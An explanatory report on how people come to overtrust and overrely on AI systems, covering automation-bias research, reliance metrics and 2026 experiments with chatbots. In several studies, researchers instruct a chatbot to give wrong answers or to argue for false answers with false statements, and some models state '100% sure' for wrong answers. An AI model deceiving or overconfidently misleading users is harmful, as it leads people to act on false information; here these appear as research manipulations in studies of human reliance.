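# Overconfidence in AI systems: how misplaced trust arises and how it affects deployment, standards and human oversight

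## What does it mean to trust an AI system too much, and how is it measured?

Overconfidence in AI systems is the belief, among people who use, build, buy or regulate them, that the systems are more reliable than they are. It causes harm when people act on it, as when a doctor accepts a wrong reading of a scan, a hospital buys software that works poorly on its own patients, or a legislator assumes that a person watching a system will catch its mistakes. The opposite error is also harmful, since people who ignore a good system lose the benefit of what it gets right.

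Long before chatbots existed, psychologists and engineers studied people trusting automation too much and too little in cockpits, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that research, describes cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which reduced their benefit.

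### Believing and acting

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean either what people believe about a system or what they do with its output. Lee and See separate the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour. An operator can therefore trust an autopilot but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

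People also rely on systems they do not much trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Many respondents did not think the tools were especially good at predicting behaviour but preferred to use them anyway, because a score lowered the personal and professional risk of the decision. Better information about accuracy would do little to reduce these judges' reliance on the tools, because they already doubt them.

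Trust is a belief and reliance is an act, so they need separate terms. *Overtrust* is believing that an AI system is more reliable or capable than it is on the task at hand. *Overreliance* is acting on AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting output that is right.

The pairing of the two acts goes back to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They traced disuse largely to false alarms. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds wrongly in only 1% of checks, but a fault occurs once in a thousand checks. Operators will hear about ten false alarms for every true one and will learn to ignore the alarm, even though its specifications look excellent. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for how that affects the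 people left working with it. Abuse can lead operators into misuse or disuse, which is a reason not to treat either as the operator's failing alone.

Two more terms describe how people come to overrely on AI systems. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because no alert appeared. *Complacency* is monitoring a system less closely when it has usually worked. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention.

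For Jovchevski and colleagues, automation bias, unlike overreliance, requires that evidence against the recommendation was available to someone with the expertise the job requires. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but only overreliance if nothing contradicts it. It is less clear how to classify chatbot users, because they often ask about things they cannot judge themselves but can usually turn to a search engine within seconds.

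### Excess trust or a shortcut?

Policy writing tends not to distinguish what people believe about an automated system from how they use it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, then describes affected users as less vigilant and as placing excessive trust in it. Researchers disagree about whether over-reliance requires excessive trust. Jovchevski and colleagues set out two accounts. On the overtrust account, which they find in Parasuraman and Manzey, people follow bad recommendations because they think too highly of the machine. On the cognitive-heuristic account, developed by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, people follow them because doing so saves effort. They use the automated cue instead of gathering information themselves, and they need not hold any particular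 opinion of the machine's authority.

Some of the best support for the heuristic account comes from a laboratory study that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*. Eighty students flew simulated flights, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. About half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended button presses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid gave six wrong directives, which the students could have caught by glancing at the other instruments. On average, they obeyed 3.92 of the six. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, estimating afterwards that about 82% of its directives were correct, when 94% were.

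That is overreliance without overtrust, at least on average. But the students gave their estimates after the session, when they might have noticed some of the errors, so their opinion of the aid could have been higher during the flights. Belief also played some part, since students who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate, or that it let them offload responsibility, committed more errors.

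The two accounts may be reconciled by considering how hard it is to check the system's recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in early work by Skitka's group, where all the relevant data were easy to see, believing that computers are superior strongly predicted following wrong recommendations. In later work the link was weak, and Skitka's group argued that attention matters more than belief once information takes effort to obtain. If that is right, each account describes a different working situation, and the disagreement over the true nature of automation bias is partly about which experiment to generalise from.

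Jovchevski and colleagues similarly distinguish *weak* automation bias, in which a person follows the machine without checking, from *strong* automation bias, in which the person follows it despite having seen contrary evidence. As an example of the strong form, they cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI figure that contradicted their own assessment. Switching improved the estimate in 29 cases and made a correct estimate wrong in 38.

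A sceptic could argue that these experts were unsure of themselves and reasonably deferred to a system with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that overtrust is a mismatch between reliance and what the system can do, so the user's self-confidence is irrelevant. This answer seems too hasty. Suppose an AI answers two-option questions correctly 80% of the time and a person 60%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the AI is right about 73% of the time, so always deferring is the best available policy even though the person will give up some correct answers. The pathologists' split of 29 to 38 does not settle the question either, since chance would often produce a gap of that size.

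Their other example is stronger. A loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy, but the scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few gig workers, but defers to it anyway because it has generally been accurate. The officer ignored a specific reason to discount the score in this case, so the mistake is clear without hindsight.

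The EU's AI Act names automation bias in its rules on human oversight, so diagnosing it correctly matters in practice. People who don't check a system's output need a reason to check it. In a study by Skitka's group, making participants accountable for their overall performance or accuracy reduced errors of both omission and commission, while accountability for the joystick task alone did not. But a person who has already seen that the output conflicts with other evidence, and deferred to it anyway, gains little from being told to check again. For that person, Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that address the trust itself, in tasks without severe time pressure. "Reflection machines" prompt users to think critically about their decision. "Defeaters" signal that the output may be unreliable and require the user to consult other indicators before deciding. Neither accountability nor prompts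 would obviously help the judges who use a risk score to protect themselves from blame. Their employers would have to change what happens to a judge who departs from the score and turns out to be wrong.

### Three measures and a worked example

An experimenter can count acts but has to ask about beliefs. Two of the basic measures therefore come from behaviour and one from a question put to the user:

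- Overreliance rate = wrong AI answers the user followed ÷ all wrong AI answers
- Underreliance rate = right AI answers the user rejected ÷ all right AI answers
- Calibration gap = accuracy the user believes the AI has − accuracy it actually has

Suppose a user answers 100 questions with two options each, and sees an AI's answer to every one. The AI is right on 80.

| | User followed | User rejected | Total |
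|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| AI answer wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The user accepted 15 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, so overreliance is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. They rejected 8 of its 80 correct answers, so underreliance is 8 ÷ 80, or 10%. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the user finishes with 72 + 5 = 77 correct. The AI alone would have scored 80, because the user corrected five errors but introduced eight.

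A user who accepted every answer without reading it would have had an overreliance rate of 100% and a better score. Because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, each percentage point of underreliance lowers the score by 0.8 of a question here, and each point of overreliance by only 0.2. A warning label might cut overreliance from 75% to 40% but also make the user warier of good answers, doubling underreliance to 20%. The label would look like a success in a study that reported only overreliance, even though accuracy would have slipped to 76%. The trade can still be worthwhile when one error is more serious than the other, as a missed tumour is more serious than an unnecessary second test, but one rate is not enough to judge it.

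The rates also need a baseline. Someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would agree with about half of its wrong answers, and score 50% for "overreliance" without relying on anything. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, make the general point: simple agreement cannot separate people who followed the AI from people who had reached the same view themselves. Researchers get round this by collecting an answer before the advice appears. They can then compute a *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the user went over to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates they use the *weight of advice*:

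Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A user who first guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice measures influence, so whether a high value is good depends on whether the advice was good.

Lee and See describe trust as calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and the calibration gap measures the mismatch. If the user in the example believes the AI is right 90% of the time, the gap is +10 percentage points, which is overtrust. A belief of 70% gives a gap of −10 points, which Lee and See call distrust. The sign of the gap does not show how the user acted. Skitka's students, for example, had an average gap of about −12 points on the aid's directives but an overreliance rate of 65%.

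A user with an average gap of zero can still overtrust the AI on some tasks. Suppose half of the questions concern arithmetic, where the AI is right 95% of the time, and half concern local tax rules, where it is right 65% of the time. A user who expects it to be right about 80% of the time on both is calibrated on average but overtrusts it by 15 points on tax. Lee and See describe this as low *functional specificity*, meaning that the person trusts the system as a whole instead of judging each function separately. A related fault is poor *resolution*, where large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

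### Chatbots, and models that change

These measures assume that somebody can mark each answer right or wrong and observe the user accept or reject it. Neither is usually possible with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. When asked to choose between two options, the model may generate arguments for both, or recommend one for a mixture of good and bad reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to score a user who accepts the argument but not the recommendation, or the reverse. The user may also never clearly accept or reject an answer. Over twenty exchanges, a user might rephrase, borrow a framing from one reply and a sentence from another, and end up with a text in which nobody can tell who contributed what.

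Scoring smaller units, such as individual claims, helps somewhat. If a reply contains ten factual claims, eight of them right, and the user keeps seven right claims and both wrong ones, the overreliance rate is 100% and the underreliance rate is 12.5%. But some claims matter more than others. One of the wrong ones may be a harmless date and the other a drug dose. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest further tools, including the edit distance between the user's draft and the final text, logs of how much AI material the user adopts at each turn, and records of whether users open the cited sources. In controlled studies, researchers can plant errors and see who catches them.

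For advice about careers or relationships, which can't be checked against known correct answers, the same paper proposes judging reliance by outcomes, so a person has overrelied if they relied on the model and did not get the result they wanted. This definition is flawed because it would count a patient who follows sound advice and stays ill as overreliant. For underreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues count a failure only when relying on the model would have brought success. Overreliance needs a matching test of whether the person would have done better without the model, which is hard to establish outside an experiment.

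Even a sound measurement of trust goes out of date when developers update or replace the model. If a user correctly believes that a model is right 80% of the time, that belief is 15 points too low for a successor that is right 95% of the time. If the user in the worked example still followed 90% of the successor's right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, the final score would be about 87%. That is roughly eight points below the AI alone, compared with three points below for the old model. The successor might also be worse than the old model at a particular task, and the old belief would then be too high for that task. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that more capable systems make mistakes that are harder to spot because their output is more convincing. Users may therefore get less warning that their trust no longer fits.

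Lee and See call keeping up with such changes *temporal specificity*, and the example of cars suggests that people get little help with it. Kahn and colleagues describe driver-assistance systems that change through an over-the-air software update, accompanied by written notes but no test or certification. They also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system transferred their trust in it to other systems, some of them possibly less capable.

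## How often do people follow wrong AI advice, and does experience correct them?

Well before chatbots existed, doctors used clinical decision support, software that suggests diagnoses, interprets test results or warns prescribers about a drug. Studies of it give some early figures for how often people follow a computer's wrong advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review of software for planning cancer treatment, cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians changed their own correct decision to the system's wrong one in 6% of cases. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of software that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

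The 6% figure includes only clinicians who abandoned a right answer, so it leaves out anyone who had no view of their own. The one-quarter figure is closer to an overreliance rate because it includes everyone who let a wrong reading stand.

Seeing the software fail did not reliably stop people from following its wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, from 2017, reports little success from exposing users to failures, training them about automation bias or prompting them to verify. Some people followed wrong advice even after opening the information that contradicted it. Making the software more accurate reduces total errors but increases automation bias, so users are less likely to catch the errors that remain.

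Those systems mostly issued short alerts and labels. A chatbot also gives reasons and answers objections, which could expose a mistake or make it more convincing. Three sets of experiments from 2026 measured what people do when a chatbot is wrong.

### Puzzles and film trivia

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tend to bring a wrong answer to mind at once. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

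Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half the trials. In the first experiment, they scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Across the three experiments, participants accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7%, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica report on the study, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Using the chatbot also raised participants' confidence, even when it had misled them.

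Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of constructing their own. They distinguish it from offloading, where someone deliberately gives a tool a discrete task, such as arithmetic to a calculator. The rise and fall in accuracy doesn't establish surrender by itself, because anyone who gave the chatbot's answer some weight, for whatever reason, would show the same pattern. The acceptance rate is better evidence, since many puzzles of this type are easy to check. For example, a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat total $1.20, not the $1.10 stated in the puzzle.

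Participants' readiness to follow the chatbot raised their accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong. If the effects measured in the first experiment stayed the same at any error rate, a chatbot would raise average accuracy on these puzzles as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. One that was right 90% of the time would raise it by 21 percentage points.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful by paying them for each correct answer and telling them after each puzzle whether they had been right. The share of faulty advice that participants rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Because the payment and feedback came together, the result does not show how much each contributed. People followed wrong answers more often if they trusted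 AI more, or if they scored lower on fluid intelligence or on enjoyment of effortful thinking.

The puzzles required an answer, but outside the laboratory people can also say that they do not know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured whether AI changes that choice. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the language model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the answers wrong.

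In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

Participants in the third experiment also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI, and with no money at stake, their average confidence was 29.6 and they got 28% of the questions right. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 and accuracy fell to 10%, so the gap between them grew from about 2 points to about 66.

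The researchers also tested whether money would make people more careful. In some conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The fourth experiment, with 843 people, reminded them of this rule at every question. Its results show where the extra wrong answers came from (the last column is the remainder after the other two):

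| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With no money at stake, access to AI added 47 wrong answers per hundred questions. On balance, about 30 of them replaced an "I don't know" and about 17 replaced a right answer. With money at stake, participants asked the AI about an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, declined to answer more often and got more right, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Under the payment rule, the average participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average participant without it.

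The AI's advice misled people even when they had not asked for it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do in search engines. With no money at stake, the share of questions that participants declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, and the share they answered correctly fell from 27% to 7%.

Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments show how people treat an AI answer of unknown quality, which is a common situation, but they do not show that people ignore good reasons for doubt. The researchers argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, following it cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people could have known, and participants had little reason to suspect that the questions had been picked because the model fails on them. Three stronger models that the researchers tried all failed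 the hardest question but often got the others right, so someone used to a good chatbot might reasonably have expected a right answer.

Convenience may also explain some of the fall in "I don't know" answers. The researchers counted blank responses and random typing as declining to answer, and unmotivated participants could copy the AI's answer instead. But convenience would not explain the jump in confidence, or why many people still followed the AI when a wrong answer cost them money.

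### Does a bad track record put people off?

Unlike these participants, regular users of a chatbot see it succeed and fail. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an adviser's track record changes how readily people follow its advice. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

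In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned it an answer to defend and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer. They had warned all participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

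In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation, while the 128 students in the second did not. Both ended with a question the student had been unsure about. The third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It ended with the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong on that question. The table shows how often participants who talked with the adviser switched to its answer on the last question.

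| Last question | Feedback | Adviser right every time before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Student sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, it made no detectable difference to the adviser's persuasiveness whether its last four answers had all been right or all wrong. Chance could explain the gap between 38% and 48%. With feedback, people relied much less on the adviser that had always been wrong.

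Even so, the 61% is hard to defend as good judgement. On questions with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can choose the other answer. Yet students who had just seen it fail four times out of four still sided with it more often than not. The researchers estimated that students this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance, so the adviser still had some influence, but less than the raw figure implies. When students were sure of their own answer, 21% followed the discredited adviser, compared with an estimated chance rate of under 3%, but they were too few for the researchers to rule out chance.

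Trust started high, although Jones and colleagues had expected participants to start out wary and defer once the adviser had proved itself. In a fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, participants switched to the AI's answer in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any track record. After four right answers the figure was 90%, an increase too small to be statistically reliable. In the first experiment, where students got feedback, reliance on the adviser that was never right fell from 56% of disagreements in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. In the second experiment, without feedback, reliance did not change systematically.

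The evidence that bad news lowers trust is stronger than the evidence that a good record cannot raise it. The AI's success rate was already 83%, which left little room for an increase, and the AI defended true answers more often in those first conversations than in the last one. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of true and false answers, a perfect record raised the AI's success rate from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this comparison, and the increase was weaker in another version of the analysis.

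Participants without feedback rejected some wrong answers without becoming warier of the adviser. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, they switched to the adviser's answer in 83% of disagreements when it was always right and in 53% when it was always wrong. Afterwards, they also rated the always-right adviser as making fewer incorrect statements. Yet on the last question they followed the two advisers equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

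Prior knowledge helps people spot errors only when they are confident in it. Across the four experiments, when people were 90% sure of their own answer, the AI was about 17 points more successful at defending a true answer than a false one. When they were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. Confidence was also a poor guide to who was right, as 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People often consult chatbots about things they do not know, which is when they are least protected against errors.

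Feedback showed participants that the adviser was unreliable but left them unsure why. In the first experiment, students who had dealt with the always-wrong adviser thought unintentional errors and instructions to mislead them were about equally likely explanations. The adviser had been instructed to mislead them. The two explanations call for different responses, because an adviser that makes unintentional errors may still be useful on other topics.

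### Would people follow a human as readily?

People usually give human advice limited weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate (a weight of advice of roughly 0.33). Capraro told IBM that participants in the film experiments seemed to let the AI decide instead of treating its answer as a second opinion. The two findings are hard to compare directly, because the film experiments had no human adviser and asked participants to choose between film details, not to estimate numbers.

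The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers directly. Adults in the United States received advice from either GPT-5 or a fellow participant, both neutrally labelled "an advisor", and everyone received feedback. Over all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. Some had agreed from the start, so the first disagreement is a cleaner test. In that disagreement, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 50% of the time.

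A good record also made more difference for AI advisers than for human ones. On the last question, participants switched to the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right, and 55% of the time if it had been right on half the earlier questions. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

This does not show that people trust machines more than they trust other people. The human advisers were ordinary participants without special knowledge, and in almost half of the conversations they had to argue against their own initial answer. Their typical message was 56 characters, compared with 237 for the AI. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Hearing bad reasoning for a correct answer gives listeners little reason to trust the adviser's next answer.

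The participants' guesses about their adviser are also evidence against a general preference for machines. Of those with a human adviser, 53% thought it was an AI, and they were about as easy to persuade as those who recognised a person. This suggests that what the adviser wrote mattered more than whether participants thought it was a person or an AI. A physics teacher might have done as well as GPT-5 on the physics questions, but the experiment did not include one.

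### From the laboratory to ordinary use

None of these experiments shows how often people act on wrong AI advice in daily life, because the researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong. The harm depends on the error rate and the share of errors that people accept. If people accepted 73% of wrong answers, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a chatbot that erred on 2% of questions would mislead them on about 1.5 questions in a hundred, and one that erred on 20% would mislead them on about 15. People may also accept a larger share of errors when errors are rare, since the work on prescribing software suggests that they check less when a system is usually right.

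The errors were also unusual. Shaw and Nave used puzzles that tempt people into mistakes, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that few viewers would remember. Jones and colleagues instructed the AI to defend its answer. A chatbot without that instruction might back down when a user objects, which would correct some errors and, if the user is wrong, introduce others. The stakes were also low, so participants had less reason to check the AI's answers than someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine. Jones and colleagues paid nothing extra for accuracy, and only 10 cents depended on each answer in the film experiments.

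It is also unclear how much of this deference is specific to AI, because none of the three projects showed people the same false answer on an ordinary web page. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a chatbot is riskier than a search engine because it gives one decisive answer, while a search may turn up sources that disagree. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they cite earlier work in which searching the internet also led people to overrate how well they could explain things.

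The closest comparison between chatbots and web pages comes from Jones's third experiment, where some participants saw only a line stating the supposedly correct answer. They switched to that answer 17% of the time, compared with 42% for people who had a conversation. But the line was labeled "LLM Assistant" and gave no reasons, so it was a poor substitute for a web page. A proper test would present the same false explanation to one group as a chatbot's reply and to another as a web article.

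### When people reject good advice

Many studies find the opposite error. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) described *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues (2019) described *algorithm appreciation*, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) surveys economic experiments, mostly from 2020 to 2026, and concludes that people neither distrust algorithms nor defer to them in general. He treats aversion and appreciation as responses to different circumstances rather than fixed traits.

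Several studies show that relying too little on AI can lead to worse results. In a hiring experiment, managers often declined to delegate to a more effective algorithm because they overestimated their own recruiting skill. They delegated more after receiving feedback on their own errors. In a field experiment on screening teachers in Ghana, a fully automated process did better than evaluators with AI assistance, because the evaluators ignored the recommendations and went back to their own ways of grading.

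People can underuse AI for reasons other than distrust of it. In another experiment in the survey, participants relied too little on both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than they were, apparently because they wanted to keep the decision for themselves. Experienced workers may also resist an algorithm because they expect to be blamed for its mistakes. Their reliance, like that of the judges who use risk scores to protect themselves, depends partly on who is held responsible for the outcome.

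The chatbot experiments and the work on algorithm aversion can be reconciled. Dietvorst and colleagues described aversion as beginning when people see the algorithm err, and Jones's participants also lost trust when feedback exposed errors. The people in the film experiments had no comparable record of errors to judge by. In all four of Jones's experiments, people who were surer of their own answer were also harder to persuade, and the managers who rejected the hiring algorithm were sure of their own judgement. The same manager might ignore a good hiring tool but accept a chatbot's false account of employment law if they were less sure of the law.

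The same person can follow wrong advice and reject correct advice on the same task. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* studied doctors and medical students diagnosing ear infections. The students had difficulty telling good advice from bad. They were the group most often misled by wrong suggestions, and also the group that most often kept their own wrong diagnoses when the suggestion was right.

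The survey includes an experiment by Chevrier and colleagues in which participants were more likely to follow deficient advice from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result. The survey therefore doesn't support a simple rule that people prefer human advice, either.

### Why personal experience teaches slowly

Feedback worked in Jones's experiments under unusually favourable conditions. The adviser was wrong all four times, and participants learned of each error within minutes. An AI system in ordinary use may fail far less often, and a user may never find out when it does.

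If a system fails on 2% of uses and each use is independent, about 36% of users would see no failures in their first 50 uses (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). On average, a user would need 200 uses to see four failures, the number Jones's participants saw in one session.

A perfect record also rules out less than people might think. To find what 50 clean uses can exclude, one asks which failure rate would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

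(1 − failure rate)^50 = 0.05, which gives a failure rate of about 5.8%

Fifty uses without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 6%. A system that fails once in 20 uses could still have produced that record. Dividing three by the number of uses without a failure gives the approximate limit.

| Uses in a row without a failure | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
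|---|---|
| 10 | above 26% |
| 50 | above 6% |
| 149 | above 2% |
| 299 | above 1% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% |

These figures assume that the user notices every failure. If the user notices only one in four, a system that fails on 2% of uses appears to fail on 0.5%, and the chance of seeing no failures in 50 uses rises from 36% to 78%. Seeing none would then be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 23%. The people who most need advice on a subject are often the least able to recognise a bad answer, so their experience is the poorest guide to how often the system fails.

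Users also learn little about how a system performs on one kind of task from using it on another. Someone who spreads 50 uses evenly over ten kinds of task has only five on each. If the system fails on 20% of one kind, there is still about a one-in-three chance that the user has never seen it fail there. An update to the model can make even long experience out of date.

Chance can also push trust too low. With the same 2% failure rate, about 18% of users will meet a failure within their first ten uses. The system will then have failed in at least 10% of their uses, five times its true rate. If they give up on it, as research on algorithm aversion suggests some will, they will never see the later evidence that would have changed their minds. Two colleagues could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same system, each reasoning from their own experience.

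People do not always use the evidence they have well, either. Irlenbusch cites an experiment in which investors cared more about returns than about whether a human or an algorithm produced them. But they struggled to tell skill from luck, so they were slow to switch to the better algorithm. In another experiment, participants did not distinguish enough between higher and lower probabilities that a machine's predictions were accurate.

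Users could estimate the failure rate more precisely by pooling their experience. A hundred people who each used the system 50 times would together see about 100 failures, enough to place the rate between roughly 1.6% and 2.4%. But someone would have to check the answers and record the results in one place. Otherwise, each user has only their own impression, and about 36 of the hundred will never have seen the system fail.

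## What makes AI output seem more reliable than it is?

People who cannot check an answer, and do not know how often the system fails, have to judge the answer by its appearance. They may rely on cues such as assured wording, a long explanation, a friendly tone or a quick reply. A cue is informative about accuracy only if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. A colleague's "I'm certain" is informative if she says it only after looking something up, but not if she says it about everything. A language model can generate assured, detailed and friendly text for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so relying on the cues that work with people can mislead users.

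### Wording and length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how much people learn about an answer's accuracy from a model's explanation. The researchers showed 301 participants questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia. The researchers also recorded the probability that each model assigned to its own answer, which participants did not see.

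The researchers compared these probabilities with participants' estimates by calculating how often each rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while participants who read the standard explanations scored 59% to 60%. The explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

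Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. That finding is less secure because the researchers had picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and on those questions GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time and PaLM2 50%. Someone used to more accurate answers from the models would have guessed too high without misreading anything. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since that measure doesn't depend on how high their estimates were overall.

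A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. The researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal probability. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a bare statement of confidence had about nine. More confident wording and longer explanations both raised participants' confidence. But longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

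For the exam questions, the models chose an answer first and explained it afterwards, so they explained wrong answers as readily as right ones. A right answer could also come with a bad reason. Asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but one of its "sure" explanations was that collisions conserve velocity, when in fact they conserve momentum.

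Whether confident wording helps indicate that an answer is correct depends on the model. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer about 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages and include an expression of certainty or doubt in every answer. The table shows how often two of the models were wrong overall and when they used strong wording such as "I am 100% sure it is".

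| Language | GPT-4o, all answers | GPT-4o, strong wording | Llama-3.1-8B, all answers | Llama-3.1-8B, strong wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% wrong | 11% wrong | 41% wrong | 38% wrong |
| French | 24% | 16% | 63% | 63% |
| German | 22% | 15% | 77% | 77% |
| Japanese | 23% | 15% | 69% | 70% |

GPT-4o was wrong less often when it used strong wording, but the answers it called "100% sure" were still wrong 11 to 16% of the time. Strong wording from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, was almost worthless as a sign of accuracy. Readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether a model's confidence is a useful sign that it is right.

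Rathi and colleagues had to prompt models for these expressions because models rarely produce them otherwise. They cite earlier work in which people relied on a plain statement, with no marker of certainty, even more than on an emphatic one. An ordinary chatbot reply can therefore seem confident just because it contains no hedge.

### Stated confidence against actual accuracy

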